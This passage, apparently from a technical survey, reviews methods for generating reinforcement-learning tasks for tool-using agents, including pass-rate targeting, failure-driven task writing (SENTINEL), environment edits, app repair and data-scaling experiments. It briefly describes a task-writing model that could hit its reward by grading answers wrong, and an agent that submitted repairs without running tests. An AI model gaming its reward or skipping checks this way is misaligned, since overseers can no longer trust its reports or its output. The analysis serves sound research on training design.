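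The second batch earns the writer the highest reward but teaches the agent nothing. Such an even split is less likely when the variations in a batch are nearly alike, but the reward doesn't discourage it. Tool-R0 avoids the problem by trying each task eight times. *SENTINEL* (2026), which writes tasks from an agent's failures, directly reports the share of mixed groups, which is 57–69% on its generated tasks.

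GenEnv reports as a success that the share of fully solved tasks per batch rose faster with its trained task writer than with the untrained one. If "fully solved" means that every attempt passed, those tasks had stopped contributing to training. The rise may be a good sign for the agent, but by the paper's own argument, a writer that hits the target success rate should produce few such tasks.

### How many attempts the theory needs

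Guo and colleagues also prove that the writer's reward will eventually favour the right tasks. Take two types of task, with true pass rates at distances Δ₁ and Δ₂ from the target, where Δ₁ is smaller. The agent makes n attempts at each type. The chance that the better-suited type fails to earn the higher reward is at most

4 exp(−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)²n).

The chance shrinks quickly as n grows, but it starts from a high value. If one type has a pass rate of 50% and the other 70%, the distances differ by 0.2. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes

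n = ln(80) / ((2/9) × 0.2²) ≈ 493

attempts at each type. Below about 156 attempts the bound is greater than 1, which is no information at all, since no probability can exceed 1.

The real error is much smaller than this worst-case bound. With 64 attempts at each of these two types, the better one would score higher about 98% of the time. With four attempts, which is how many variations GenEnv appears to make per example, it would score higher 40% of the time, tie 37% of the time and score lower 23% of the time. The comparison would still be right more often than wrong, but the writer would need many batches to learn from it.

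The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't change between attempts, but GenEnv updates the agent every epoch. Attempts from earlier epochs therefore reflect a weaker agent, and a writer that relies on them will tend to write tasks that are too easy for the current one.

Making enough attempts takes a lot of compute when each one involves dozens of tool calls. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces them with a probe, a small predictor that estimates the pass rate from a model's internal activity. Using the estimate as the writer's reward roughly doubled the share of coding tasks at the right level of difficulty. The safeguards that the paper tried were only partial, and they increased variety but lost some of that gain. The method also targets a fixed agent, so a builder would have to update the probe or the writer during training.

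### What a 50% pass rate can hide

A task can have a 50% pass rate because it is ambiguous rather than moderately difficult. Suppose a customer with two cards on file asks an agent to "put it on my card" without saying which, and the verifier accepts only one. An agent that picks at random passes half the time. The task is ideal by every measure in this section, since the variance is at its maximum and 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures.

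The agent can learn nothing useful from guessing which card will be accepted. If the accepted card varies between first and second on the list from task to task, each update still changes the model, but the updates cancel out on average. If the first card is always the accepted one, the agent learns to charge it without asking. Guo and colleagues' argument does not account for this because p(1 − p) measures only the size of an update, which can be large even when the update is pure noise.

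An erratic verifier has the same effect. If it rejects one success in ten at random, a task that the agent always solves appears to have a 90% pass rate, and 57% of groups of eight will be mixed. When a group contains a single wrong rejection, GRPO gives that attempt a score of about −2.6 and the other seven about +0.4, so the model moves sharply away from an attempt that was as good as the rest. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of failures on an impossible task, a third of the groups will be mixed, and a lone false success will score about +2.6, which moves the model sharply toward a failed attempt.

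Training a writer towards a 50% agent success rate can make such tasks more common, because the writer's reward doesn't depend on why the agent failed. GenEnv's writer also supplies the grading, so if the agent can solve every task in a batch, the writer can still reach the target by getting half the expected answers wrong.

Tool-R0 partly guards against this. It checks that the expected call fits the listed tools and that the call's values appear in the request, and it has the agent rate whether the call makes sense for the request. Before training the agent, it also drops tasks on which the agent's answers don't consistently match the writer's. But the writer and the agent start from the same model, so they may make the same mistakes.

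A builder can look for these faults with a few more runs. Running the verifier several times on the same finished attempt will expose random verdicts. Running a stronger agent on the task helps detect ambiguous instructions. The stronger agent should pass a task of medium difficulty more often, but it can't do better than 50% at guessing which of two cards the verifier accepts, unless it asks and gets an answer.

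Even with a clear task and a reliable verifier, the pass rate doesn't show what the agent needs to practise. An agent that completes half of its returns might fail the rest because it chooses the wrong order or because it issues refunds before the customer confirms. A writer that sees only the 50% pass rate can't tell which, and will probably write more returns of the same kind.

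## Generating tasks from the agent's failures

Unlike a pass rate, the records of an agent's failed attempts show which mistakes the agent makes. A language model can read those records and write tasks that the agent will fail unless it stops making those mistakes.

*SENTINEL* describes a system that generates tasks from the agent's failures throughout reinforcement learning. The agents trained on the simulated bank in τ-Knowledge and the shop and airline in τ²-Bench, making eight attempts at each task. A larger model, Kimi K3, reads the attempts, writes the new tasks and plays the customer.

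### What the writer does with each kind of task

What Kimi K3 writes depends on how the agent has done so far:

- If the agent passed all eight of its latest attempts at a task, Kimi writes a harder variant. The rules and tools stay fixed, so the difficulty has to come from the customer or the records. The customer might give the deciding detail only when asked, or a balance might be just past a limit.
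- If the agent has failed two whole groups of attempts, Kimi first decides whether the agent or the task is at fault. If it is the agent, Kimi finds the step where it goes wrong and writes a shorter task around that step.
- If the agent passes some attempts and fails others, Kimi sorts the failures into failure modes. A failure mode is a situation together with the mistake the agent makes in it, such as filing an unjustified dispute because a customer has miscalculated their cash back and keeps insisting. The new task puts a different customer in the same situation.
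- At most once every three rounds of writing, Kimi explores. It looks for rules that training has barely used and guesses what the agent might get wrong there.

It matters whether the agent or the task is at fault, because a broken task can make a capable agent fail. The developers replayed 2,572 failed attempts at the banking tasks and found several tasks that no correct agent could pass. In eight of them, the tool for closing an account saved whatever reason the agent typed, but the expected database contained no typed reason, so an agent that gave any reason failed. The developers repaired this before their experiments. Otherwise, the system might have generated a series of tasks to teach account closing to an agent that already knew how to do it.

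In the first 45 training steps at the bank, Kimi completed 97 tasks that passed all checks, and the agent trained on 78 of them:

| Why Kimi wrote the task | Accepted | Used in training | Gave at least one mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on a partly solved task | 50 | 36 | 28 |
| Harder variant of a mastered task | 26 | 22 | 11 |
| Easier variant of a never-solved task | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Exploration | 6 | 6 | 4 |

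Tasks generated from partly solved ones most reliably produced mixed groups, which contain both successful and failed attempts. Easier variants were often still too hard for the agent, and it sometimes solved the harder ones on every attempt.

The system uses such results to share out the next tasks. It counts a task as a hit if it turns out to be informative and as a miss if it doesn't, and looks at the last 30 results for each source. The hit rate is

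h = (hits + 2) / (hits + misses + 4).

A source with a higher hit rate gets a larger share of the new tasks. Adding 2 to the hits and 4 to the total starts an untested source at 50% and keeps a few lucky results from counting too much. By round 29, partly solved tasks had 27 hits in 30, so h was 29/34, or 85%. Exploration had four hits in five, so its h was 6/9, or 67%, but the limit of one task every three rounds kept its share small.

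A second formula divides training between the benchmark's own tasks and the generated ones. If the agent initially passes a share p₀ of its attempts at the original tasks, the generated tasks get up to

ρ = 0.5 + 0.5(p₀ − 0.5)

of the groups. An agent that starts at 70% therefore spends up to 60% of its groups on generated tasks. Among these, the chance of picking a task is proportional to p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the agent's recent pass rate on it.

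### From a missed fee to a new task

One of the bank's original tasks has a customer with three accounts who asks the agent to check the ATM fees for November. There are nine errors, and the agent must refund the right amount to each account. On its first eight attempts, the agent passed once. It usually found most of the errors and missed one, such as a $400 withdrawal abroad that cost the customer $15 when the fee should have been 3%, or $12. Kimi named the failure mode "incomplete multi-item audit" and wrote a new task for it in four steps:

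1. **Finding the rules.** Kimi searches the bank's documents for the rules that decide the outcome and quotes each one. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in its document, so Kimi can't invent a rule.
2. **Building the task.** Kimi writes the customer, the records and the reference solution. The new customer points out an obvious error, a $3 fee charged twice, and asks the agent to check the rest. An agent that fixes the obvious error and stops will miss a $600 withdrawal abroad with a $20 fee that should have been $18.
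3. **Running the solution.** A program checks that the records contain the facts the task depends on, then runs the reference solution. Any errors go back to Kimi for correction.
4. **Review.** Kimi reads the task again alongside the full documents and rejects it if, for example, a correct agent could reach a different outcome.

The third step is the most dependable because a program does it, while in the fourth Kimi reviews its own work.

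When the agent trained on the new task, it passed between five and seven of eight attempts per group until it mastered the task at step 44. On the original task, it improved from one pass in eight to five, then dropped to four and later to two. Kimi found that the agent was now miscounting the free withdrawals on one account, and wrote a chain of three more tasks about that mistake. Practice tasks can therefore be very specific, but correcting one mistake may help little on a task where the agent can make many others.

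### Six attempts out of 120

The developers compared agents trained this way with agents trained by ordinary GRPO on the original tasks alone. Both groups started from the same fine-tuned models.

| Setting and model size | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | SENTINEL | Extra passes with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 27 billion parameters | 48.3% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 6 of 120 attempts |
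| Bank, 9 billion | 39.2% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 3 of 120 |
| Shop, 4 billion | 75.8% | 85.0% | 88.3% | 4 of 120 |
| Airline, 4 billion | 68.8% | 76.2% | 81.2% | 4 of 80 |

The agents attempted each of the bank's 40 test tasks and the shop's 40 three times, and each of the airline's 20 four times. The five-point gap at the bank is therefore a difference of six attempts out of 120. Each of those two scores has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points, so the gap could easily be luck.

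The developers also saved a copy of the model every two steps and reported the one with the highest test score. They did this for both methods, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but it inflates both scores and makes the gap less certain. Luck is a less likely explanation for the whole table, because SENTINEL scored higher in all four settings, and also did so when its score was averaged over five neighbouring copies. If each setting were a coin toss, one method would come out ahead in all four only one time in 16.

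The evidence on mixed groups is firmer because it comes from every group in training. Their share rose from 57.7% with GRPO to 61.2% with SENTINEL at the bank, from 56.6% to 64.1% in the shop and from 43.0% to 56.7% at the airline. The generated tasks caused the increase. At the airline, 73.3% of groups on generated tasks were mixed, compared with 44.8% on the original tasks, many of which the agent already passed every time.

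### Does the diagnosis matter?

To find out which parts help, the developers trained the larger banking agent on other sets of tasks:

| New tasks in training | Test score | Passes out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 55.8% | 67 |
| Full method, 78 tasks used | 60.8% | 73 |
| Written without seeing how the agent failed | 55.8% | 67 |
| Written from the agent's failures before training began | 56.7% | 68 |
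| All the tasks from an earlier SENTINEL run, available from the start | 56.7% | 68 |
| Only tasks from partly solved ones | 60.0% | 72 |
| 100 untargeted tasks | 57.5% | 69 |
| 486 untargeted tasks | 58.3% | 70 |

Removing the diagnosis eliminated the benefit, even though the writer still had information on whether to make a task easier or harder. After step 15, about half of the groups on these tasks were mixed, compared with 57–69% for the full method.

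Tasks written in advance went out of date during training. The agent mastered the easier ones, which then left the pool, and by steps 31–45 it failed every attempt in 49.3% of the groups of attempts at the remaining tasks, compared with 23.3% for the full method. Reusing tasks from an earlier run failed for a similar reason, since the agent met the difficult tasks from late in that run at the start of its own training.

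The developers conclude that targeting tasks matters more than increasing their number, because 78 targeted tasks produced better results than 486 untargeted ones. The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap is three attempts and the agent had already seen the untargeted tasks. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned to imitate 463 successful attempts at them, which probably explains why it passed every attempt in 54.7% of the groups. The run with 486 tasks also left out the bank's 57 original training tasks, while the full method kept them. A fairer comparison would have used fresh untargeted tasks alongside the original ones.

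Two other projects support targeting. The first, *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), sent a model back into AppWorld and BFCL to explore near places where the agent had failed, given inconsistent results or forgotten how to do something. The model turned what it found into new tasks. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, this raised the AppWorld score to 35.7%, compared with 30.4% when the exploration was random, a difference of nine tasks out of 168. On BFCL, the score was 63.0% with targeted exploration and 60.5% with random exploration.

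The other project, *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), looked at successful attempts as well as failed ones, because agents often do odd things that don't stop them from passing. A model labeled whether each attempt showed the abilities its task needed, such as finding the right customer record. *TRACE* kept an ability for training if its absence accounted for at least 10% of the failures and was at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. A generator then built a practice environment for each ability it kept.

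On τ²-Bench, Kang and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-30B's score from 32.9% to 48.2%, while ordinary GRPO reached 37.8% with more than four times as many attempts. They also trained a separate add-on to the model for each ability, so better tasks may account for only part of the gap. The method also depends on the verifier. If the verifier doesn't check for missing confirmations, as is the case in τ-bench, agents will skip the confirmation about as often in passes as in failures, and the method will discard the problem when it compares the two.

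### Keeping the verifier and changing the world

A new task needs a new verifier, which may be wrong. EnvHarness, by Huang and colleagues, avoids this by changing what happens around an existing task and keeping its goal and its verifier. One of their examples, from the household benchmark ALFWorld, is to put a clean mug on a desk. Software between the agent and the environment can alter it in three ways:

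- A *Stage* changes the starting state by carrying out some actions before the agent arrives. It might put the mug in a drawer and close it.
- A *Contract* changes which actions the agent can take or what it sees. It might cut the description of the room to two sentences, so that the agent has to look around.
- A *Chain* adds another task, such as heating a potato, and requires both original verifiers to accept the result.

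To choose a change, a model reads five attempts by the agent at the task and looks for a recurring mistake. It then writes the code for a Stage, a Contract or both, and has the agent try five more times. If the changed task is too easy or impossible, the model revises the code, up to five times. This automatic process excludes Chains because the model can't easily observe the joined environments.

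One coding agent, for example, tended to submit repairs without running the test that was supposed to pass. The model wrote a Contract that rejected any submission until the tests had run.

EnvHarness gives precise control over difficulty. On 100 ALFWorld tasks, with ten attempts at each, only 6% originally had a pass rate between 40% and 60%, because the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed. After EnvHarness's changes, 80% fell in that range. Unlike GenEnv, EnvHarness measures each task separately.

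Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on the altered tasks scored 87.9% on ALFWorld's familiar test tasks, compared with 81.4% when trained on the originals. On unfamiliar tasks it scored 88.8%, slightly below the 89.6% from training on the originals. Its success rate on WebShop was 67.4%, up from 66.0%. Tips from the altered tasks, which had helped on ALFWorld, also helped on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was 52.6%, compared with 49.9% using tips from the original tasks.

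EnvHarness can make an environment unrealistic even though it keeps the original verifier. One Contract made a standard Python test runner appear to be missing, and the agent learned to work around it. That workaround is useful on a machine where the program really is missing but wastes effort elsewhere. EnvHarness also can't create new goals except by joining existing ones, so a builder with only five shop tasks will still lack variety. It also needs an environment that can be reset, which rules out a real customer's account.

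### Repairing the application first

Generated applications have more faults than established benchmarks, so a failure in one is weaker evidence about the agent. In Echoverse, Pandya and colleagues therefore use each failed attempt to test the application, the task and the verifier as well as the agent. AI agents inspect the running application, its code and its database to decide what went wrong. If the application is at fault, they repair it before the task is used for training. They are not allowed to make a goal easier just to raise the pass rate.

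One repair can make many tasks usable. In EchoStay, a copy of a lodging site, a faulty control for the number of guests blocked a set of bookings. Fixing it raised the share that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In a forum application, repairs to the pages and faster loading raised the number solved in one set of 37 tasks from 0 to 36. In a chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

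A model trained on the first version of EchoStay scored 16.2%, and one trained on the repaired version scored 38.5%. Each model was tested on the version it was trained on, with that version's tasks. Some of the increase therefore comes from a test with fewer broken tasks, and the scores don't show how much more the second model had learned. Pandya and colleagues argue that separating these effects makes little sense, because a site that can't record the number of guests can't have a task that requires one, but they could still have tested both models on the repaired site.

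The remaining failures show what the agent needs to practise. When agents kept failing at date pickers, the calendars used to select a day, the project generated 100 small sites with date pickers of six basic types. It did the same for search filters. Training on date pickers raised the success rate on types the model had never seen from 34.0% to 54.0%, and adding filters raised it to 57.3%.

Training on filters alone raised the same score to 50.7%, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar date pickers would have come from practice with a different control. The two controls may share a skill, such as checking that a click has worked. Targeting the date picker itself added only a few points, so the result supports building tasks around a specific weakness less strongly than it first appears to.

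Across all twelve applications, training a 9-billion-parameter model on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4 raised its average score from 36.5% to 67.1%. Reinforcement learning on five of the applications then raised the score on a held-out set of 125 tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. These results show that the applications are good for training, but it is unclear how much the cycle of failures and repairs contributed, because there was no comparison without it.

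### Do tasks fitted to one agent run out?

In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that a system that learns from failures writes new tasks only around situations its agent has reached in the original tasks, which may do little to help with other kinds of work. Failures also become rare as the agent improves, leaving the system with less and less material for new tasks.

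Their alternative, for agents that work on a command line, makes tasks harder without consulting the agent. They describe a solution as a series of situations σ and skills κ, and define the difficulty of a solution ξ with L steps as

D(ξ) = Σₜ [−log p(σₜ₋₁ | g) − log p(κₜ | σₜ₋₁, g)], for t = 1 to L.

Here g is the goal, and p is how common a situation or skill is in the world, regardless of what a particular model has learned. With natural logarithms, a skill that people use half the time in that situation adds about 0.7, and one they use 1% of the time adds 4.6. An unusual situation, a rare skill or an extra step can therefore make a task harder.

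Suppose the task is to restart a crashed web server. A model could make this harder by putting the server on a read-only disk, making the usual restart command fail, or adding a damaged database that the agent has to restore first. Fan and colleagues start with 500 tasks and apply such edits repeatedly, for up to 15 generations. One model proposes each change and another reviews the plan. The new task must then pass three checks: the reference solution works, an agent that does nothing fails, and a reviewing model finds no other defects.

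Nobody has a table of how common every skill is. Fan and colleagues suggest that a research agent could estimate the probabilities by searching the web, but they measure the finished tasks by pass rate and number of turns. On average, a single edit that lengthened the task lowered Claude Opus 5's pass rate by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for an edit that changed the situation and 4.0 points for one that changed the skill.

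In the standard setting, the pass rates of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's Hy4 preview all fell to zero within 15 generations. This is good evidence that the tasks get harder for more than one model. However, a pass rate of zero may also mean that the tasks have become impossible for an agent, which can happen even when their reference solutions still run.

In training, an agent starts with the earliest generation of each task and moves on only after passing at least seven of eight attempts. For comparison, Fan and colleagues built a system that writes tasks from the agent's failures and another that merges several difficult tasks into one. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tasks for all three, and each supplied the same number. These are the best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 during 200 steps of training:

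| Source of tasks | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| The agent's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merged tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is larger than SENTINEL's and is measured over more attempts. Five runs of 89 test tasks make 445 attempts, so 8.6 points is about 38 attempts. Like SENTINEL's developers, Fan and colleagues report the best of many copies of each model, but that alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large in both models.

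Fan and colleagues' failure-driven baseline was weak, however. It checked for new failures only once every 50 steps, while SENTINEL went through 29 rounds of task writing in its first 45. A step doesn't involve the same amount of training in both projects, but SENTINEL's ablation shows how quickly such tasks go out of date. When its developers generated all the tasks in advance, most of the benefit was gone by step 45. The baseline also produced only harder tasks, with no easier variants for an agent that was stuck and no exploration of unused rules. The result shows that environment evolution beats an infrequent, simple form of failure-driven generation, but nobody has yet compared it with SENTINEL.

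Their own method also depends on the agent, whose current pass rate determines when it moves to a harder generation of tasks. The paper gives no benchmark score for training on the same tasks in random order, so some of the advantage may come from the ordering. Ordering seems to matter a lot, since SENTINEL's reused tasks gave poor results when an agent could meet any of them from the first step.

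Other projects partly support the objection that failures run out. By EnvHarness's third round on coding tasks, the agent passed every attempt at about a third of the training tasks, and the system couldn't find an acceptable harder version of any of them. Each change either made no difference or reduced the pass rate to zero. SENTINEL found 26 failure modes in its first ten rounds on banking tasks, 15 more in the next ten and six after that. It found none in the last three rounds but was still producing mixed groups, because a known mistake can supply many tasks, and their harder variants don't need a new failure to start from. However, 45 steps is a short run, and the agent was still failing about two-fifths of the test attempts.

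There is less evidence that fitted tasks generalise poorly. None of these projects tested the claim directly by training one agent on tasks written from another's failures. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing transfer between tasks, by drawing tips from five of ALFWorld's six task types and testing on the sixth. Tips from altered tasks beat tips from the original ones on four types, tied on one and lost on one, and the average rose from 60.6% to 63.7%. SENTINEL's test tasks come from the same bank, shop and airline as its training tasks, so its scores can't show whether fitted tasks generalise poorly. Fan and colleagues trained and tested their agents only on command-line work.

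A bank training one agent on its own rules has little reason to care whether the tasks would suit another model. It needs the agent to stop giving in to customers who have miscalculated their cash back, and a task about that is easy to write once somebody has seen the failure. A laboratory training a general agent for months has more reason to worry about running out of useful tasks. It could use both methods, relying on edits like Fan and colleagues' for new difficulties once the agent rarely makes the known mistakes.

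## Dividing a budget among tools, tasks and data

Suppose a builder has a budget of 4,096 training tasks. The builder could write 512 requests for each of eight apps, or 64 requests for each of 64 apps. Another option is to write only 16 requests for each of the 64 apps and set each request in four different databases, so that "buy a red mug" appears in one shop with many red mugs and in another with only one left. Szot and colleagues compared such splits in October 2026 by training 849 models on different selections of tasks from SynthAPI, their pipeline for generating apps and tasks.

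### Four numbers to choose

SynthAPI builds the apps first. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without internet access, invents apps in eight categories, such as shopping, finance and messaging. For each app, it lists what a user can do ("Initiate a return", for example), defines the data this requires, and writes the tools in Python. The tools can access the database only through four functions that create, read, update and delete records, so the environment can log every change. The 64 finished apps have 10,472 tools in total, with a median of 144 per app, and about 60% of the tools change data.

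To make tasks, the pipeline picks an app and a few of its listed activities, usually two. Gemini writes short requests that use them, and the pipeline gives it the earlier requests to avoid repeats. Gemini then writes the other parts of each task, and the pipeline discards tasks that fail the usual two-sided check of the verifier.

The builder controls four numbers:

- **A**, the number of apps.
- **T**, the number of requests per app.
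- **S**, the number of starting databases per request. The request, verifier and solution stay the same.
- **D**, the number of batches of data in each database. One batch holds what the task needs, and the others hold distractor data.

The number of tasks is N = A × T × S. Raising D makes each database more crowded but doesn't add tasks.

The full collection has 458,752 tasks. Szot and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on one successful trajectory per task. They scored the models on AppWorld and on 100 tasks from four new SynthAPI apps. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means no improvement over the model before fine-tuning and 1 means the best result any of their models reached.

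### When more apps and databases pay off

With 64 to 512 tasks, eight apps gave the best results. With 4,096 or more, 64 apps were clearly better. Szot and colleagues suggest that a small set of tasks is more useful when the agent can become familiar with a few apps. Spreading 512 tasks over 64 apps leaves only eight tasks per app, while a typical app has 144 tools.

The lower end of that range is less informative than it sounds, because every app in this experiment had at least eight tasks. With 64 tasks, eight apps was the only option, and 64 apps could be included in the comparison only at 512 tasks.

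At larger budgets, the models trained on eight apps stopped improving sooner. Even 1,024 requests per app used only about half of a typical app's tools, so the models hadn't run out of new things to practise. An agent apparently learns less about unfamiliar apps from more requests for the same apps than from a few requests for new ones.

The best number of databases per request also grew with the budget. One worked best up to 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. With 512 tasks, using four databases per request leaves only 128 different requests, which is probably too few.

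Szot and colleagues repeated the comparison of app counts on data from SimSAT, Lee and colleagues' simulator, which has 50 apps. With 128 to 512 tasks, 32 apps generally did worse than eight or 16, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 did better than 16. This is useful support because SimSAT uses a language model in place of working software, but they tested no more than 1,024 tasks and didn't vary the databases.

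### What distractor data adds

SynthAPI prompts Gemini to generate distractor records that plausibly belong to the customer's account, such as a second delivery address, and that differ from those in earlier batches. The records must not make the verifier pass early or stop the reference solution from working.

Szot and colleagues compared one, two and four batches, and found that four were much better at large budgets. They describe a single batch as the minimum the task needs, but their prompt for that batch also asks for some irrelevant records, so they compared a little distractor data with a lot.

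Some of the advantage may come from the test, because all 100 tasks from the new SynthAPI apps have the maximum amount of distractor data. The models trained with four batches had therefore practised on similar databases. AppWorld also contains distracting records, but it wasn't made by the same pipeline.

Other evidence on distractors is mixed. *ACC* (2026) turned agents' trajectories into long documents and used them to train models to read long texts. When it removed distractors from the search and coding documents, scores fell by 3.3 and 3.8 points on a test of tracking references through a conversation, but rose by 13.7 and 2.2 points on a test of following links in a graph. Neither test involves using tools.

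Extra records are also only one kind of distraction. *AutoGym* (2026) gives each task a budget of distractors of three kinds:

- misleading content, such as a column of last month's draft figures beside the final ones,
- awkward tools, such as a search that finds 150 results but returns 50 per page,
- limits on access, such as a relevant-looking file that the agent isn't allowed to open.

Irrelevant tools can also hurt performance. In *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, the strongest agent completed 12.4 points more of the work without the distracting tools. SynthAPI's agents have to pick the right tools from a long list in every task, but Szot and colleagues didn't vary the irrelevant tools separately.

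### A formula for the score

Szot and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, separately for each model size:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

P is the predicted score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other lower-case letters are constants fitted to the data. The part with A, S and D sets a ceiling on the score, and this ceiling rises with the number of apps, the number of databases per request and the amount of distractor data. The part with T gives the fraction of the ceiling that the model reaches, which rises with the number of requests per app.

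For the 9-billion-parameter model, the constants are c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With one database per request and two batches of data, the formula gives these scores:

| Tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.60 | 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.67 × 0.97 = 0.65 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |

The model trained on 64 apps has a higher ceiling than the one trained on eight, but it gets only 65% of the way there with 512 tasks and 90% with 4,096. The model trained on eight apps is already close to its ceiling with 512 tasks, so it gains little from eight times as many.

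To test the formula, Szot and colleagues left out the quarter of the runs that used the most computing and predicted their scores from the rest. Some of those runs used 16 times as much computing as any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.0285 on average, while those of a formula based only on the number of tasks were off by 0.1706. The task-only formula makes the same prediction for any two splits of the same size, so its large error is good evidence that the split matters.

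In the formula, apps, databases and distractor batches are interchangeable because only their product matters. Sixteen apps with four databases per request would have the same ceiling as 64 apps with one. This is probably too simple, since a new app adds tools and a new database doesn't. The test also used more computing but not more variety, so nobody knows whether the ceiling keeps rising beyond 64 apps.

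### Splitting 32,768 tasks two ways

Szot and colleagues then trained models on two sets of 32,768 tasks. The narrow set has 32 apps (A), 1,024 requests per app (T), one database per request (S) and two batches of data (D). The broad set has 64 apps, 128 requests per app, four databases per request and four batches. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the smallest and largest models in this comparison. For the last column, the models went through all 458,752 tasks up to four times.

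| Test | Parameters | Untrained | Narrow | Broad | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, challenge set | 4 billion | 14.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| | 27 billion | 61.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |
| AppWorld, normal set | 4 billion | 47.5 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 81.0 |
| | 27 billion | 81.8 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 90.6 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 4 billion | 27.3 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 51.1 |
| | 27 billion | 54.4 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
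| ASTRA-Bench | 4 billion | 57.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| | 27 billion | 80.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 82.3 |

The broad set produced better results in every comparison, including those for the 9-billion-parameter model. On AppWorld's challenge set, it raised the small model's score by 6.6 points and the large model's by 0.3, or about one task out of 417.

The broad set was better by an average of 2.9 points across the four tests and three model sizes. Using 14 times as many tasks and more passes through them added another 11.2 points. A better split is worth having because it requires no extra tasks, but it doesn't replace a larger budget. On AppWorld's normal set, the small and large models trained on the broad set still did slightly worse than with no training.

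The formula predicts a gain of about 0.05 for the small model and 0.03 for the large one, roughly the same as its average error at each size. A builder could use it to rule out bad splits, but not to choose reliably between two reasonable ones.

The two sets differ in all four numbers, so the scores don't show which change helped most. The broad set needs twice as many apps and batches of data, but only 8,192 requests and verifiers instead of 32,768. That could make it cheaper for a builder who has people check the verifiers.

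### Earlier data that made models worse

Training on some earlier synthetic data made models worse. Szot and colleagues trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models on Nemotron-Agentic, NVIDIA's set of 335,000 trajectories with simulated tools. Scores fell in five of eight comparisons, including from 27.3% to 15.9% for the smaller model on BFCL. Szot and colleagues blame the data's short and relatively simple tasks. Training on ToolAlpaca, an older dataset with simulated tools, lowered the smaller model's score on AppWorld's normal set from 47.5% to 25.7%.

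In these comparisons, the models trained on all of SynthAPI's tasks outscored those trained on any earlier dataset. On AppWorld's challenge set, they led models trained on SimSAT, the strongest competitor, by 7.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 11.6 at 9 billion. On BFCL, where Szot and colleagues used older Qwen3 models for consistency with earlier work, the leads were only 2.0 and 3.7 points.

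Szot and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show whose tasks are better, because the training differed so much. The closest competitor on BFCL at 4 billion parameters was *EnvFactory* (2026), which used 1,622 conversations for supervised fine-tuning and 953 for reinforcement learning. SynthAPI used about 180 times as many tasks and scored two points higher, so *EnvFactory*'s result may be the more impressive one for a builder who can produce only a few thousand tasks.

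### Two other tests of variety

Chen and colleagues, whose DIVE method writes questions from the results of real tool calls, also compared more tools with more tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,000 or 48,000 trajectories that used either finance tools alone or tools from finance, medicine, biology and academic research. These are plain averages of the ten test scores they list:

| Trajectories | Finance (174 tools) | Four fields (373 tools) |
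|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 21.9 | 29.9 |
| 48,000 | 27.0 | 31.8 |

Adding fields raised the average by 8.0 points, and adding trajectories raised it by 5.1. Some of the gain from adding fields came from training in fields that the tests cover, such as medicine. But the score on GAIA, a general test of research questions, also rose, from 32.0% to 50.5%.

The paper's headline comparison makes more data look less useful than it can be. It compares the 12,000 trajectories from four fields with up to 48,000 that used only a search tool and a web browser. Quadrupling the search data raised the average score by about one point, but that data was at a disadvantage because the tests mostly need other tools. The finance data shows that more tasks can help when the tools are more varied. DIVE's tools look up and process information but don't change stored data, so the experiment provides no evidence about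 using several databases.

SynthAPI's experiments used only imitation, because running reinforcement learning for every split would have cost too much. They also left out the simulated user. In *ScaleEnv*, Tu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated user. They generated 16 domains, such as job seeking and pet care, with about 50 tools each, and spread a fixed total of 1,024 tasks over two, four, eight or 16 of them. With each increase in the number of domains, the model solved more tasks at least once in four attempts on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, whose domains were not in the training set.

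The gains hadn't levelled off at 16 domains, which fits SynthAPI's finding that variety starts to help somewhere between 512 and 4,096 tasks. Tu and colleagues never varied the number of tasks, so their experiment can't support their conclusion that variety matters more than the number of tasks.

The paper also compares models trained on two different sets of four domains. They averaged 13.8% and 13.3% on VitaBench, compared with 9.8% before training, so the gain didn't depend much on the choice of domains. The paper describes the two sets as non-overlapping, although both include job seeking.

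SynthAPI's tasks also stay within a single app. This may not be a serious limitation, since its models improved on AppWorld, where many tasks combine several apps. *CrossEnv*, which trains on tasks that span environments, found that its models improved on combinations of familiar environments that had not appeared together in training. Neither project directly compared single-environment tasks with tasks that span several.

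### Which apps, and at what price?

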